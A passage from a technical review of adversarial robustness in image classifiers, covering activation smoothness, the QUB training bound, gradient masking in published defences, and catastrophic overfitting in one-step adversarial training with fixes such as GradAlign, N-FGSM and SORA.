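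Their explanation is less convincing. They argue that an activation with too little curvature makes the network nearly linear and limits what it can learn. But within each family, changing α only rescales the curve, since $\sigma_\alpha(x)=\sigma_1(\alpha x)/\alpha$. A network with α = 1 can match one with any other α by multiplying the weights and biases before each unit by α and dividing the weights after it by α, so every value of α allows exactly the same functions. But α can change how easily training finds them. The best range probably depends on the typical size of the units' inputs, which normalisation layers and weight decay influence, so it might shift in a network that uses these differently.

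Yu and colleagues attribute the harm from too much curvature to sharper minima in weight space. In networks with ordinary training, they found that the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights were lowest in the same range of 4 to 10. They did not report the curvature with respect to the pixels, so we can't tell from this result whether the most robust networks were also the smoothest around their inputs. Every robust network in the study was also trained on attacked images, so the experiments show that the activation affects how well adversarial training works, but not that a smooth activation makes a network robust on its own.

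### Replacing the adversarial loss with an upper bound

You and Lee combine attacked images with an explicit penalty on how far the logits move. They start from the fact that cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, with no Hessian eigenvalue above ½. Let $f$ be the vector of logits, $p$ the class probabilities on the original image and $e_y$ a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the loss in the logits is $p-e_y$. Writing $\Delta=f(x+\delta)-f(x)$ for the change in the logits, a second-order Taylor expansion gives the bound

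$$\ell(x+\delta)\;\le\;\ell(x)+\Delta\cdot(p-e_y)+\tfrac14\|\Delta\|^2.$$

The right-hand side is their training loss, the quadratic upper bound (QUB). Suppose the logits are (2, 0), the first class is correct, and an attack changes them to (0, 1). The clean loss is 0.13, the linear term is 0.36 and the quadratic term is 1.25, for a total of 1.73. The actual loss on the attacked image is 1.31. The bound is higher because its quadratic term uses the highest possible curvature all the way from the old logits to the new ones.

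For small perturbations, the linear term is close to $\delta\cdot\nabla_x\ell(x)$, the slope term that FGSM maximises, so reducing it flattens the loss around the image. The quadratic term penalises any change in the logits, including changes that don't raise the loss. QUB does not specify which attack to use and can replace the loss in most existing methods. The table shows its effect on a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using the version that keeps the new loss throughout training.

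| Training attack | Clean accuracy, before → after QUB | AutoAttack accuracy, before → after QUB |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-CKPT, one step | 90.0% → 87.6% | 37.2% → 41.5% |
| N-FGSM, one step | 81.2% → 80.8% | 45.2% → 47.0% |
| FGSM-PGI, one step | 81.5% → 80.5% | 48.4% → 48.4% |
| PGD, ten steps | 81.5% → 80.2% | 48.3% → 49.9% |

The initially weakest method gained the most, while FGSM-PGI gained nothing under AutoAttack, though its accuracy under PGD rose slightly. QUB also tended to lower the top eigenvalue of the input Hessian, so robustness and smoothness mostly improved together. FGSM-RS became less robust with QUB on this network but gained 1.5 points with it on a WideResNet, so its failure here may depend on the particular training run.

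The bound also gets looser as the logits move further, so QUB should help less at larger budgets. You and Lee found this with ten-step PGD, where the gain was 2.1 points at a budget of four levels and 0.7 points at sixteen. They also found that switching gradually from QUB back to the usual adversarial loss during training generally preserved more clean accuracy but lost part of the gain in robustness.

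### Where the best robust accuracies came from

The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's July 2026 survey of RobustBench classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, and 75.28% under AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The average robust accuracy of all 98 models in the category is 53.4%, and the most recent of them date from 2024.

The record comes mostly from scale. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised it from about 71% to 74% by training on 300 million generated images, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Their recipe includes a smoothness term, through the TRADES loss with β = 5, but so did the earlier recipe they built on. The three-point gain came from more data, more computation and a better balance between model size and dataset size.

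You and Lee also trained a WideResNet with TRADES, without the generated images, and measured 51.9% under AutoAttack, 22 points below the result from Bartoldson's team. Both recipes include the TRADES penalty, so it can't explain the difference. Bartoldson's team also used label smoothing, weight averaging and a different activation function, which may account for a few of those points. Switching from ordinary adversarial training to TRADES on the same network gained 2.1 points, and adding QUB gained 1.7. The tuned activations gained about three points over ReLU on a ResNet-18. These gains come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough and they don't necessarily add up.

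The activation in the 74% recipe is SiLU, another name for Swish with α = 1. Its peak second derivative is 0.5, far below the range that Yu and colleagues recommend. A sharper curve might therefore improve the record further, or the advantage of sharper curves might disappear at this scale. Yu and colleagues used much smaller training runs, so their experiments don't show which is true.

*MeanSparse* (2024), a modification applied after adversarial training, added about the last percentage point to the record. Before each activation function, it replaces values close to a channel's average with that average, which blocks small variations that an attacker could exploit. This flattens the network's response without a smoothness penalty. It also makes the gradient zero over the flattened range, which could cause gradient-based attacks to miss adversarial examples, so it matters that AutoAttack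 includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients.

The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to networks with 6 million to 316 million weights, trained on 5 million to 100 million images from generators of varying quality. Extra computation was best used mainly to enlarge the network when the images were poor, and to enlarge the network and the dataset at nearly the same rate when they were good. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) likewise concludes from earlier work that low-quality data limits the benefit of scaling.

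The same scaling laws predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, and that reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times more than the 74% network took. Part of the limit comes from the test. In a small study with human viewers, Bartoldson's team estimated that about 10% of the images AutoAttack produced against their best network no longer fit their original labels. A network smooth enough to keep the original labels on those images would score higher on the leaderboard but classify the images differently from people.

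## When do small gradients give a false impression of robustness?

Attacks such as FGSM and PGD need a gradient that points towards higher loss. If the gradient at an image is zero or points in a useless direction, these attacks fail even when an adversarial example is nearby. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it can make a fragile network look smooth and robust.

### A flat loss with a steep rise nearby

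Suppose a two-class network has a loss of 0.1 at some image, and the loss stays at 0.1 until one pixel has changed by 0.02. It then climbs to 2.1 over the next 0.001 and levels off. The predicted class changes when the loss passes log 2, which happens once the pixel has changed by about 0.0203, or just over five pixel levels. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to eight levels can therefore fool the network. But the gradient at the image is zero, so FGSM doesn't move the pixel, and PGD never leaves the image if it starts there.

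A random start would solve the one-pixel problem, because about 18% of the permitted changes fool the network. It helps much less when the loss depends on many pixels. Suppose the loss has the same shape but depends on the average change over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, with each change first multiplied by a fixed sign of +1 or -1. An attacker who knew the signs could raise this average to 0.031. Random changes mostly cancel out, so their average has a standard deviation of only about 0.0003. A random start would have to land 62 standard deviations from zero to reach the adversarial region.

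In this example the gradient and the Hessian are both zero at the image, but neither determines how far away the adversarial example is. Bounding that distance requires a limit on how fast the gradient changes across the whole budget. With a zero gradient, the earlier curvature bound gives a safe distance of $\sqrt{2c/\nu}$, where $c$ is the rise in loss needed for a misclassification and $\nu$ is the highest curvature along the way. Here $c$ is 0.59, so a curvature below about 1,200 throughout the budget would rule out any adversarial example within eight levels of the one pixel's value. The curvature in this example has no upper limit, because the slope jumps from 0 to 2,000. The local linearity error γ is 2.0, which would expose the problem if the search for γ found the steep part.

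Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attached a similar warning to their theorem, noting that a network with small gradients can still be vulnerable to small perturbations.

### Saturated outputs

A confident network can produce a flat loss without anyone intending it. If the computer rounds the correct class's probability to 1 and the others to 0, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the logits, $p-e_y$, is exactly zero, and so is the gradient with respect to every pixel.

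*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a vanishing gradient in a network that decides whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. For one image, the logits were 49.2 and −48.6. The second class's probability should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but it came out as zero and the gradient vanished. For a similar image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1, the probability was about 10⁻¹⁶ and the gradient was nonzero. A gradient that small can still be enough for an L∞ attack, which uses only the signs of the gradient's entries.

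The team then attacked their networks with AutoAttack's version of PGD, once using cross-entropy and once using the difference between the two logits, which doesn't saturate. The table shows robust accuracy for two ResNet-20s, one trained only on clearly empty or filled bubbles and the other trained on ambiguous marks as well.

| Training images | Loss the attack maximises | Budget 8/255 | Budget 32/255 | Budget 255/255 |
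|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
| With ambiguous marks | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clear marks only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear marks only | Logit difference | 100% | 92.1% | 0% |

The 100% accuracy at a budget of 255/255 can't reflect real robustness, because that budget lets the attacker replace the image with any other. But gradient masking doesn't always mean a network is fragile. The network trained on clear marks kept 92.1% accuracy at 32/255 under the better attack, whereas the other network had no robustness even at 4/255. Neither network included a defence, so ordinary training produced the masking.

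### Irregular surfaces

Large gradients can also mislead an attack. The one-pixel loss $0.1+30x+0.1\sin(1000x)$ rises overall and passes log 2 at about $x=0.019$, or five pixel levels. But the sine term can be steeper than the linear term, so the gradient points the wrong way at about 40% of points. An attack that starts at zero and takes very small steps gets stuck at the first local maximum, $x=0.002$, where the loss is only 0.25.

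In one dimension, larger steps can step over ripples in the loss, but with thousands of pixels, each step combines thousands of unreliable gradient signs. Randomised defences also make gradients unreliable, because the attacker gets a different gradient each time the network processes the same image.

### Seven of nine defences in 2018

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed, without proof, robustness against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that follows directly from a defence's design. New attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partially.

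| Defence | How it spoils the gradient | Dataset | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Converts pixels to strings of 0s and 1s | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs by their distances to neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off units at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
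| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Runs a long search for a more likely image | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Searches for a matching generated image | MNIST | 55% |

These figures are for the defences without added adversarial training. Five of the tests used an L∞ budget of about 8/255, and the other two used L2 limits. Local intrinsic dimensionality was proposed for detecting adversarial examples and wasn't intended as a full defence.

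Thermometer encoding shows how the attacks worked. With ten levels, it turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel leaves this code the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attackers used the real encoding to compute the network's output, but replaced it with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. This gradient was slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the attack. For randomised defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

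Thermometer encoding had also been combined with adversarial training, with a reported accuracy of 80%. The new attack lowered this to 30%, while adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%. The encoding made the network less robust, probably because it also weakened the attack used in training.

The other two defences were adversarial training with PGD, which kept 47% accuracy, and a variant of it that kept 15% at half the perturbation budget. Athalye's team couldn't lower either below its published claim. Nine papers from one conference are a small sample, but a later evaluation broke all thirteen of the defences from 2018 to 2020 that it examined, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). Masking also doesn't require a component without a usable derivative. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) found strong masking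 in fully differentiable networks.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Masking can also come from a training penalty that seems to encourage smoothness. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, penalised the distance between a network's logits on a clean image and on an attacked copy. They claimed state-of-the-art robustness on ImageNet, with 27.9% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 16/255 against a targeted attack, which is designed to produce one particular wrong label.

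A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the released network under the same kind of attack and measured 0.6% accuracy. The attack produced its chosen label 98.6% of the time, and an attack that accepted any wrong label reduced accuracy to 0.1%. They needed no new technique. The original evaluation code ran PGD for 20 steps. Increasing this to 100 already lowered accuracy considerably, and the final attack ran for up to 1,000.

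Engstrom's team also plotted the loss around test images, using the sign of the gradient as one direction and a random vector of 1s and −1s as the other. Around some images, logit pairing had made the surface "bumpier" than an ordinary network's and lowered the loss close to the image. This is consistent with PGD needing more steps against the network trained with logit pairing than against an ordinary one, though both ended up with roughly 0% accuracy. The plots cover only a few images and would be weak evidence alone, but the attack results don't depend on them. However, the researchers who proposed logit pairing said their published figures came from different networks, which they hadn't released.

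TRADES has a similar objective, since it also penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings but different random seeds. A normal run had 24.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. An unstable run, whose loss surface was jagged, had 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack, so choosing between the networks by PGD accuracy would have favoured the less robust one.

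The problem depended heavily on β, the strength of the penalty. With a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, it appeared in all ten runs at β = 1, seven of ten at β = 3 and none at β = 6. Some runs recovered later in training. Each trained network therefore needs its own test, but these results don't count against TRADES in general.

### Later defences and smooth plots

A more recent defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", adds noise to copies of the image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that its loss surface was extremely spiky. Fixing the random choices made the surface much smoother, although a significant local minimum remained. AutoAttack left 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, but attacks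 tailored to the defence left about 11%. One of the defence's creators discovered that a bug in an earlier version of this evaluation had allowed perturbations ten times too large.

*Keep It Real* (2025) describes a similar failure in a defence that compresses and reconstructs each image before classification. One compressor, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used gradients computed through it, but its robust accuracy collapsed under gradient-free attacks and attacks that used an approximate gradient.

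A plot of a smooth loss surface would not establish that such defences are robust. *DRIFT* (2025), which passes images through randomly chosen filters, offers a nearly flat plot as evidence against gradient masking. The plot covers steps of up to 3/255 along two random directions, and the loss varies by only about 0.00005. Like other plots along random directions, this one mostly misses the gradient, and a saturated network could produce the same plot. If the directions have length one, as the paper's term "orthonormal" implies, the steps also change a typical pixel by much less than one intensity level. None of this shows that DRIFT is fragile, and no outside team appears to have re-tested it. There also appears to be no published case from 2025 or 2026 of an outside team breaking a defence whose creators had used a smooth loss surface as evidence.

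Measurements along the path of an attack can also fail to reflect differences in robustness. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded how the loss rose and how consistently the gradient pointed in one direction during 20-step PGD attacks. Both measurements were similar across adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies. The study was small and used only one compact network design and images of clothing.

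### Checks for a claim of smoothness

One way to detect masking is to compare an attack with another that should be at least as strong. If the supposedly stronger attack does worse, it is failing for some reason other than robustness. Athalye and colleagues listed several such warning signs, and most of the checks below follow from them.

If the loss is nearly linear across the perturbation budget, more attack steps should make little difference. If adding steps lowers accuracy a lot, the shorter attack hadn't finished, as with logit pairing, and the loss surface is less regular than claimed. During training on one-step attacks, a network can also suddenly lose its robustness to many-step attacks while still resisting one-step ones. A one-step attack that beats a many-step attack is a stronger warning, because the longer attack must be getting stuck. If extra steps change nothing, the attack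 may have found the maximum or may be stuck on a plateau.

Li's team measured whether an attack had finished by calculating how much further the loss could rise within the perturbation budget if the loss were linear around the attack's last point. A high value indicates an irregular loss surface. But on a plateau the gradient is zero, which makes the measure zero too, so it can miss saturation.

Random restarts test whether the loss has separate local maxima. If accuracy keeps falling with more restarts, single runs are stopping at different maxima, and the reported accuracy is too high. If restarts change nothing, the loss may be smooth, or the flat region may be too large for a random start to escape. Mahmood and colleagues warn that random starts don't reliably fix zero gradients, which can reappear after the first step.

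Gradient-free attacks should normally do worse than gradient attacks because they have less information. When they do better, gradient masking is the likely reason. In the unstable TRADES run, Square Attack alone lowered accuracy to about 12%, compared with 28.7% under PGD. CURE passed this check, since the gradient-free SPSA attack found fewer adversarial examples than PGD. Passing is only moderate evidence against masking, because searching thousands of dimensions without gradients is inefficient.

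Adversarial examples made for another network can test whether small gradients are stopping an attack from finding a defence's weaknesses. In its original paper, thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under a gradient attack, but only 67% on examples made for a different network. The other network can also be a copy of the defended one without the suspect component. Zhang's team used a simple average in place of the step that combines the layers' predictions, attacked that version, and tried the resulting images on the real defence. Accuracy fell from 54.0% to 32.6%. If transferred examples fail, the defence isn't necessarily robust, because the two networks may make different mistakes.

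A larger perturbation budget should never raise accuracy under attack, because it still allows every smaller perturbation. Accuracy should also reach zero once the attacker can replace the whole image. The ballot networks failed both checks. But an attack that succeeds at a huge budget can still miss adversarial examples at a small one. Unlimited attacks on the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence produced recognisable images of the target class, which had seemed to show that the gradients were useful.

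Researchers can also check an attack by running it on a network that is certain to have adversarial examples. Zhang's team used an existing method that retrains the last layer so that every input has a nearby input that the network classifies differently. The attack from the defence's original evaluation passed this test only 60% of the time, so its failures against the real defence were weak evidence of robustness.

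## Why does training on one-step attacks sometimes collapse?

Adversarial training with a one-step attack such as FGSM takes a fraction of the compute of PGD training, but it can fail abruptly. After gaining robustness over many passes through the data, a network can lose nearly all its robustness to stronger attacks within a single pass, while still resisting FGSM. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. It is closely tied to smoothness, because FGSM is guaranteed to find the worst L∞ perturbation only if the loss is linear within the allowed perturbation range.

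### What a one-step attack saves

Training on seven-step PGD takes eight forward and eight backward passes through the network per batch, including the weight update, while training on FGSM takes two of each. Wong and colleagues measured times close to this four-to-one ratio on CIFAR-10, where an epoch took 105 seconds with seven-step PGD and 25 seconds with FGSM.

FGSM training took 6.3 minutes to reach 45% accuracy against PGD attacks, and PGD training took 17.5 minutes. The gap is less than fourfold because PGD training needed fewer passes through the data. The original PGD recipe from Mądry's group took 83 hours on the same hardware with a different network, so most of the time saved since then came from changes that help both methods, such as a better learning-rate schedule and half-precision arithmetic.

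### How the collapse unfolds

Suppose that moving an image $t$ pixel levels along the FGSM direction gives a two-class loss of $0.1+0.4t-0.05t^2$. With a budget of eight levels, FGSM goes straight to $t=8$, where the loss is 0.1, the same as at the original image. At $t=4$ the loss is 0.9, which is above log 2, so the network misclassifies the image there. Training on the FGSM example doesn't directly lower this peak, because it uses only the loss at $t=8$. Bending the loss down at $t=8$ reduces the training loss just as well as flattening it between the original image and $t=8$.

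In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) trained a variant of ResNet-18 with FGSM on CIFAR-10. Around the 13th pass through the data, accuracy under ten-step PGD suddenly dropped and accuracy under FGSM jumped, on both training and test images. The same thing happened when they trained on a one-step version of DeepFool, so the problem is not specific to FGSM.

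Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse at intervals of 25 to 100 batches. The first sign was a change in the direction of the training perturbation, whose cosine with a PGD perturbation fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell only after that, from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy under a weak three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, so anyone testing with that attack would have thought the network had improved. Images with small margins tended to lose their robustness first.

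The loss bends mainly in the direction of the training attack. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Kim and colleagues, which found that the loss becomes distorted along the one-step perturbation. Teymourian's team tested this on CIFAR-10 by taking a collapsed network that had trained on steps of eight levels and attacking it with FGSM steps of different sizes.

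| Training and test attack | 3 levels | 5 levels | 9 levels | 13 levels | 17 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM training, FGSM attack | 38.2% | 91.3% | 58.1% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| FGSM training, PGD attack | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Ten-step PGD training, FGSM attack | 70.9% | 64.1% | 50.9% | 40.7% | 31.5% |

For the network trained on PGD, a longer step always reduced accuracy more. The collapsed network lost more accuracy at a step of three levels than at any longer step, and at five levels its accuracy was above the 83.8% that such networks averaged on clean images. Accuracy can be higher than on clean images because FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label.

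### Random starts and noise

Wong and colleagues found that a small change often prevents the collapse. They moved each pixel by a random amount within the budget, computed the gradient there, took one step, and clipped the total change to the budget. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy under a strong attack, PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, for a budget of eight levels.

| Starting point | Step size | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
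|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8 levels | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Perturbation from the previous batch | 8 levels | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| Random | 8 levels | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 10 levels | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random | 16 levels | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD training | – | 82.5% | 50.7% |

Wong's team wrote that the random-start method is as effective as PGD training. That is true compared with the older published results, but PGD training was still 4.6 points ahead when both used the same faster schedule.

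In the row with 16-level steps, a pixel that starts anywhere between −8 and 8 and moves up by 16 reaches 8 or higher, and clipping sets it to exactly 8. Every pixel therefore ends at the edge of the budget, as it does without a random start, and the collapse returns. With a step of 10, about 63% of pixels end at the edge and the rest are spread between 2 and 8 levels.

These results have two possible explanations. The random start makes the perturbations more varied, but clipping also makes them smaller on average, and the loss can curve less over a smaller step. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) introduced N-FGSM, which helps separate the two explanations because it starts from stronger noise and doesn't clip the result to the budget. With the recommended settings (noise of up to 16 levels and a step of 8), the typical (root-mean-square) change to a pixel is about 12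 levels, compared with 8 for plain FGSM. N-FGSM still avoided the collapse in the paper's experiments, so smaller perturbations can't fully explain why noise helps.

### Gradient alignment and GradAlign

Random starts still fail at larger budgets, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed in 2020. They proposed to train against the loss of linearity itself. Their measure, gradient alignment, compares the direction of the loss gradient at an image with its direction at a random point within the budget:

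$$\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x),\,\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta)\big),\qquad \eta_i\sim\text{Uniform}(-\varepsilon,\varepsilon).$$

A value of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. Gradients of (2, −1) and (4, −2) have an alignment of 1 even though the slope has doubled. Ignoring the gradient's size is sensible for FGSM, because the attack uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, which are the same in both. Alignment is a narrower measure than the local linearity error γ, which would also reflect the change in slope.

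GradAlign adds a penalty to the loss on the attacked images:

$$\ell(x+\delta)+\lambda\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x),\,\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta)\big)\Big),$$

with λ = 0.2 as the recommended setting on CIFAR-10. In the comparison by Teymourian's team, it used the same random-start attack as Wong's method, with ten-level steps, so the penalty was the main difference between the two. On a small ResNet-18 variant, which didn't collapse in either case, both methods reached 42.5% under AutoAttack. On a WideResNet-28, random-start FGSM ended at 0.0% and GradAlign at 43.6%.

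Reducing the penalty takes a lot of computation because it requires differentiating through a gradient. De Jorge and colleagues report that N-FGSM matches or beats GradAlign and trains three times as fast. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) points out that fixes of this kind can take as long as many-step training, which defeats their purpose.

### Does lost linearity cause the collapse?

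The collapse requires the loss to become nonlinear, because a network with a linear loss that resisted FGSM would also resist PGD. Researchers disagree about what causes the nonlinearity. Some treat it as the problem to prevent, while others see it as a symptom of the network fitting one particular kind of perturbation.

GradAlign's result on the WideResNet supports the first view, because penalising misaligned gradients prevented the collapse without changing the attack. The results with 16-level steps and N-FGSM support the second, since they changed only the perturbations. These findings are compatible if the collapse is a feedback loop. Bending the loss down at the usual attack point lowers the training loss and weakens the attack, so training then does less to lower the loss at other perturbations within the budget. A linearity penalty discourages the bend directly. Varied perturbations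 make it less useful, because lowering the loss at one distance no longer lowers it at every distance used in training.

Other experiments suggest what might start the loop. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) reports that features in the data can cause the collapse if they identify the class but small perturbations can alter them. In *ZeroGrad*, Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) attribute the collapse to tiny gradient entries, because FGSM moves a pixel by the full step even if its gradient is almost zero and could easily change sign. Their method leaves such pixels unchanged, which prevented the collapse in their experiments. But in the later tests by Teymourian's team, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.1% on the ResNet-18 variant and 0.0% on the WideResNet. Tiny gradients may contribute to the collapse, but removing them with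 a fixed threshold doesn't reliably prevent it.

In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare a collapsed network to one with a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger pattern. They found patterns in the perturbations that distinguish the classes, which is consistent with the unusually high FGSM accuracy. They propose repairs such as fine-tuning or reinitialising part of the network. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that collapsed networks almost completely lose the features that several classes share, but this observation doesn't establish what causes the collapse.

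Pan's experiments help explain why training doesn't undo the collapse. He compared the network's current weights with a running average of its recent weights, which stayed robust for longer. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Minimizing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the network back towards the robust weights.

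He then tried resetting the weights to their average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images fell more than eight points below its best, using a one-step method with extra penalties that collapsed in half its runs. In one run, resetting at the first abnormal drop led to a final accuracy of 50.6% under AutoAttack. Raising the threshold to ten points delayed the reset by one pass through the data, and the final accuracy was 7.9%. Resetting did not work for plain FGSM training, because the average weights eventually drift too. This suggests that the slow drift in weights explains the failure to recover better than it explains the start of the collapse.

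### SORA and epsilon overfitting

Teymourian and colleagues use the term "epsilon overfitting" for the pattern in their FGSM tests, where a network does well at some step sizes and badly at others. Their explanation is that training with a fixed and fairly large step lets the network lower the loss in the narrow regions the attack reaches, without lowering it across the whole budget. When they trained with larger steps, FGSM accuracy peaked at larger steps, which supports this explanation. But the peak isn't exactly at the training step. The network in the table above had higher accuracy at a step of five levels than such networks averaged at eight, so it had not simply memorised one distance.

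Their method, SORA, estimates how far the loss keeps rising along the attack direction and adjusts the step to match. Let $g$ be the gradient used to make the attack, $p$ its sign, and $g'$ the gradient at the attacked image. The ratio

$$r=\frac{p\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

is the slope along the attack direction after the step, divided by the slope before it. If the loss is quadratic and $r<1$, it peaks at a step of

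$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-r},$$

where $\alpha$ is the step just taken. In the earlier example, the slope is 0.4 at the image and −0.4 after eight levels. So $r=-1$, and the formula gives a step of four levels, which is where the loss peaks. If $r$ is 1 or more, the slope hasn't fallen, and SORA uses the largest step it allows.

This second-order information takes almost no extra computation, because training already computes $g$ for the attack and nearly all of $g'$ for the weight update. But $g'$ is computed too late to change the current attack, so SORA keeps a running average of $r$ and applies it to the next batch. It also replaces $\alpha$ in the numerator with a constant of 0.02, about five pixel levels, and caps $\alpha^*$ at twice the budget. Each pixel value then gets its own random step between zero and $\alpha^*$. With a budget of eight levels, $\alpha^*$ stays at its cap of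 16 until $r$ falls below about 0.68, so the average step is eight levels unless the loss bends substantially.

PertAlign, the cosine between the same two gradients $g$ and $g'$, gives a warning signal. In one FGSM run, it began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD. Gradient alignment fell at the same time, but it takes extra computation.

The next table shows the team's own comparison of accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of eight levels. PathMNIST contains small images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet results are for a WideResNet-28, and the PathMNIST results are for the ResNet-18 variant.

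| Training method | Forward / backward passes | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 variant | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 2 / 2 | 42.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| GradAlign | 3 / 2 | 42.5% | 43.6% | 7.7% | – | 0.8% |
| N-FGSM | 2 / 2 | 44.0% | 45.3% | 23.7% | 16.6% | 1.9% |
| SORA | 2 / 2 | 43.8% | 45.0% | 23.8% | 14.3% | 35.5% |
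| PGD, 2 steps | 3 / 3 | 42.3% | 42.7% | 22.3% | – | 40.8% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 / 11 | 46.2% | 47.2% | 25.2% | – | 50.7% |

SORA and N-FGSM are nearly tied on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, SORA's step stayed at its cap for almost all of training, so its adaptive part had little effect. On Tiny-ImageNet, N-FGSM was 2.3 points more robust, though SORA's clean accuracy was six points higher. The robustness result contradicts the team's claim that SORA matches or beats the best fast methods in every setting.

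On PathMNIST, removing the adaptive step lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random choice of step for each pixel value lowered it by only 0.2 points. Adapting the step to the curvature therefore helped much more than varying it randomly on this dataset, which weakens the case that variety is crucial.

The comparison on PathMNIST also favours SORA somewhat, because the team calibrated SORA's adaptive settings on that dataset but ran the other methods with settings recommended for older benchmarks. A smaller step raised N-FGSM's PathMNIST accuracy under ten-step PGD from 18.8% to 37.1%, but lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 48.7% to 39.8%. GradAlign stayed below 9% on PathMNIST at every regularization strength they tried. SORA is sensitive to tuning too, since raising its constant from 0.02 to 0.05 cut its PathMNIST accuracy from 45.6% to 19.9%. Two-step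 PGD beat SORA on PathMNIST by 5.3 points under AutoAttack, with only 50% more passes.

On the standard datasets, one-step training can now come close to many-step training. Pan uses a benchmark of about 20 fast methods, which doesn't include SORA. The best published method in it reached 50.1% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.5% for PGD training with weight averaging. Pan's method reached 50.45%, and on CIFAR-100 it reached 27.2%, slightly above the 26.9% for PGD training, in about half the time. None of his four CIFAR-10 runs with resets collapsed, but four runs can't rule out a true collapse rate as high as 53%. In a separate run, one of his networks lost its robustness on test images while its accuracy under PGD on the held-out images stayed high, so the check that triggers a reset would have missed the collapse.

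## Is the adversarial loss a smooth function of the weights?

Adversarial training usually smooths the loss as a function of the image, but the adversarial loss may not be a smooth function of the weights. Each permitted perturbation of an image gives a different loss for the same weights, and the adversarial loss is the highest of them. The maximum of several smooth functions can have kinks. For example, θ and −θ are both straight lines, but the larger of the two is |θ|, which has a kink at zero. The smoothness of the adversarial loss depends on how the worst-case input moves as the weights change. Kinks matter because gradient descent chooses each step from the slope at the current weights, and that slope is wrong on the far side of a kink.

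### A kink with one weight

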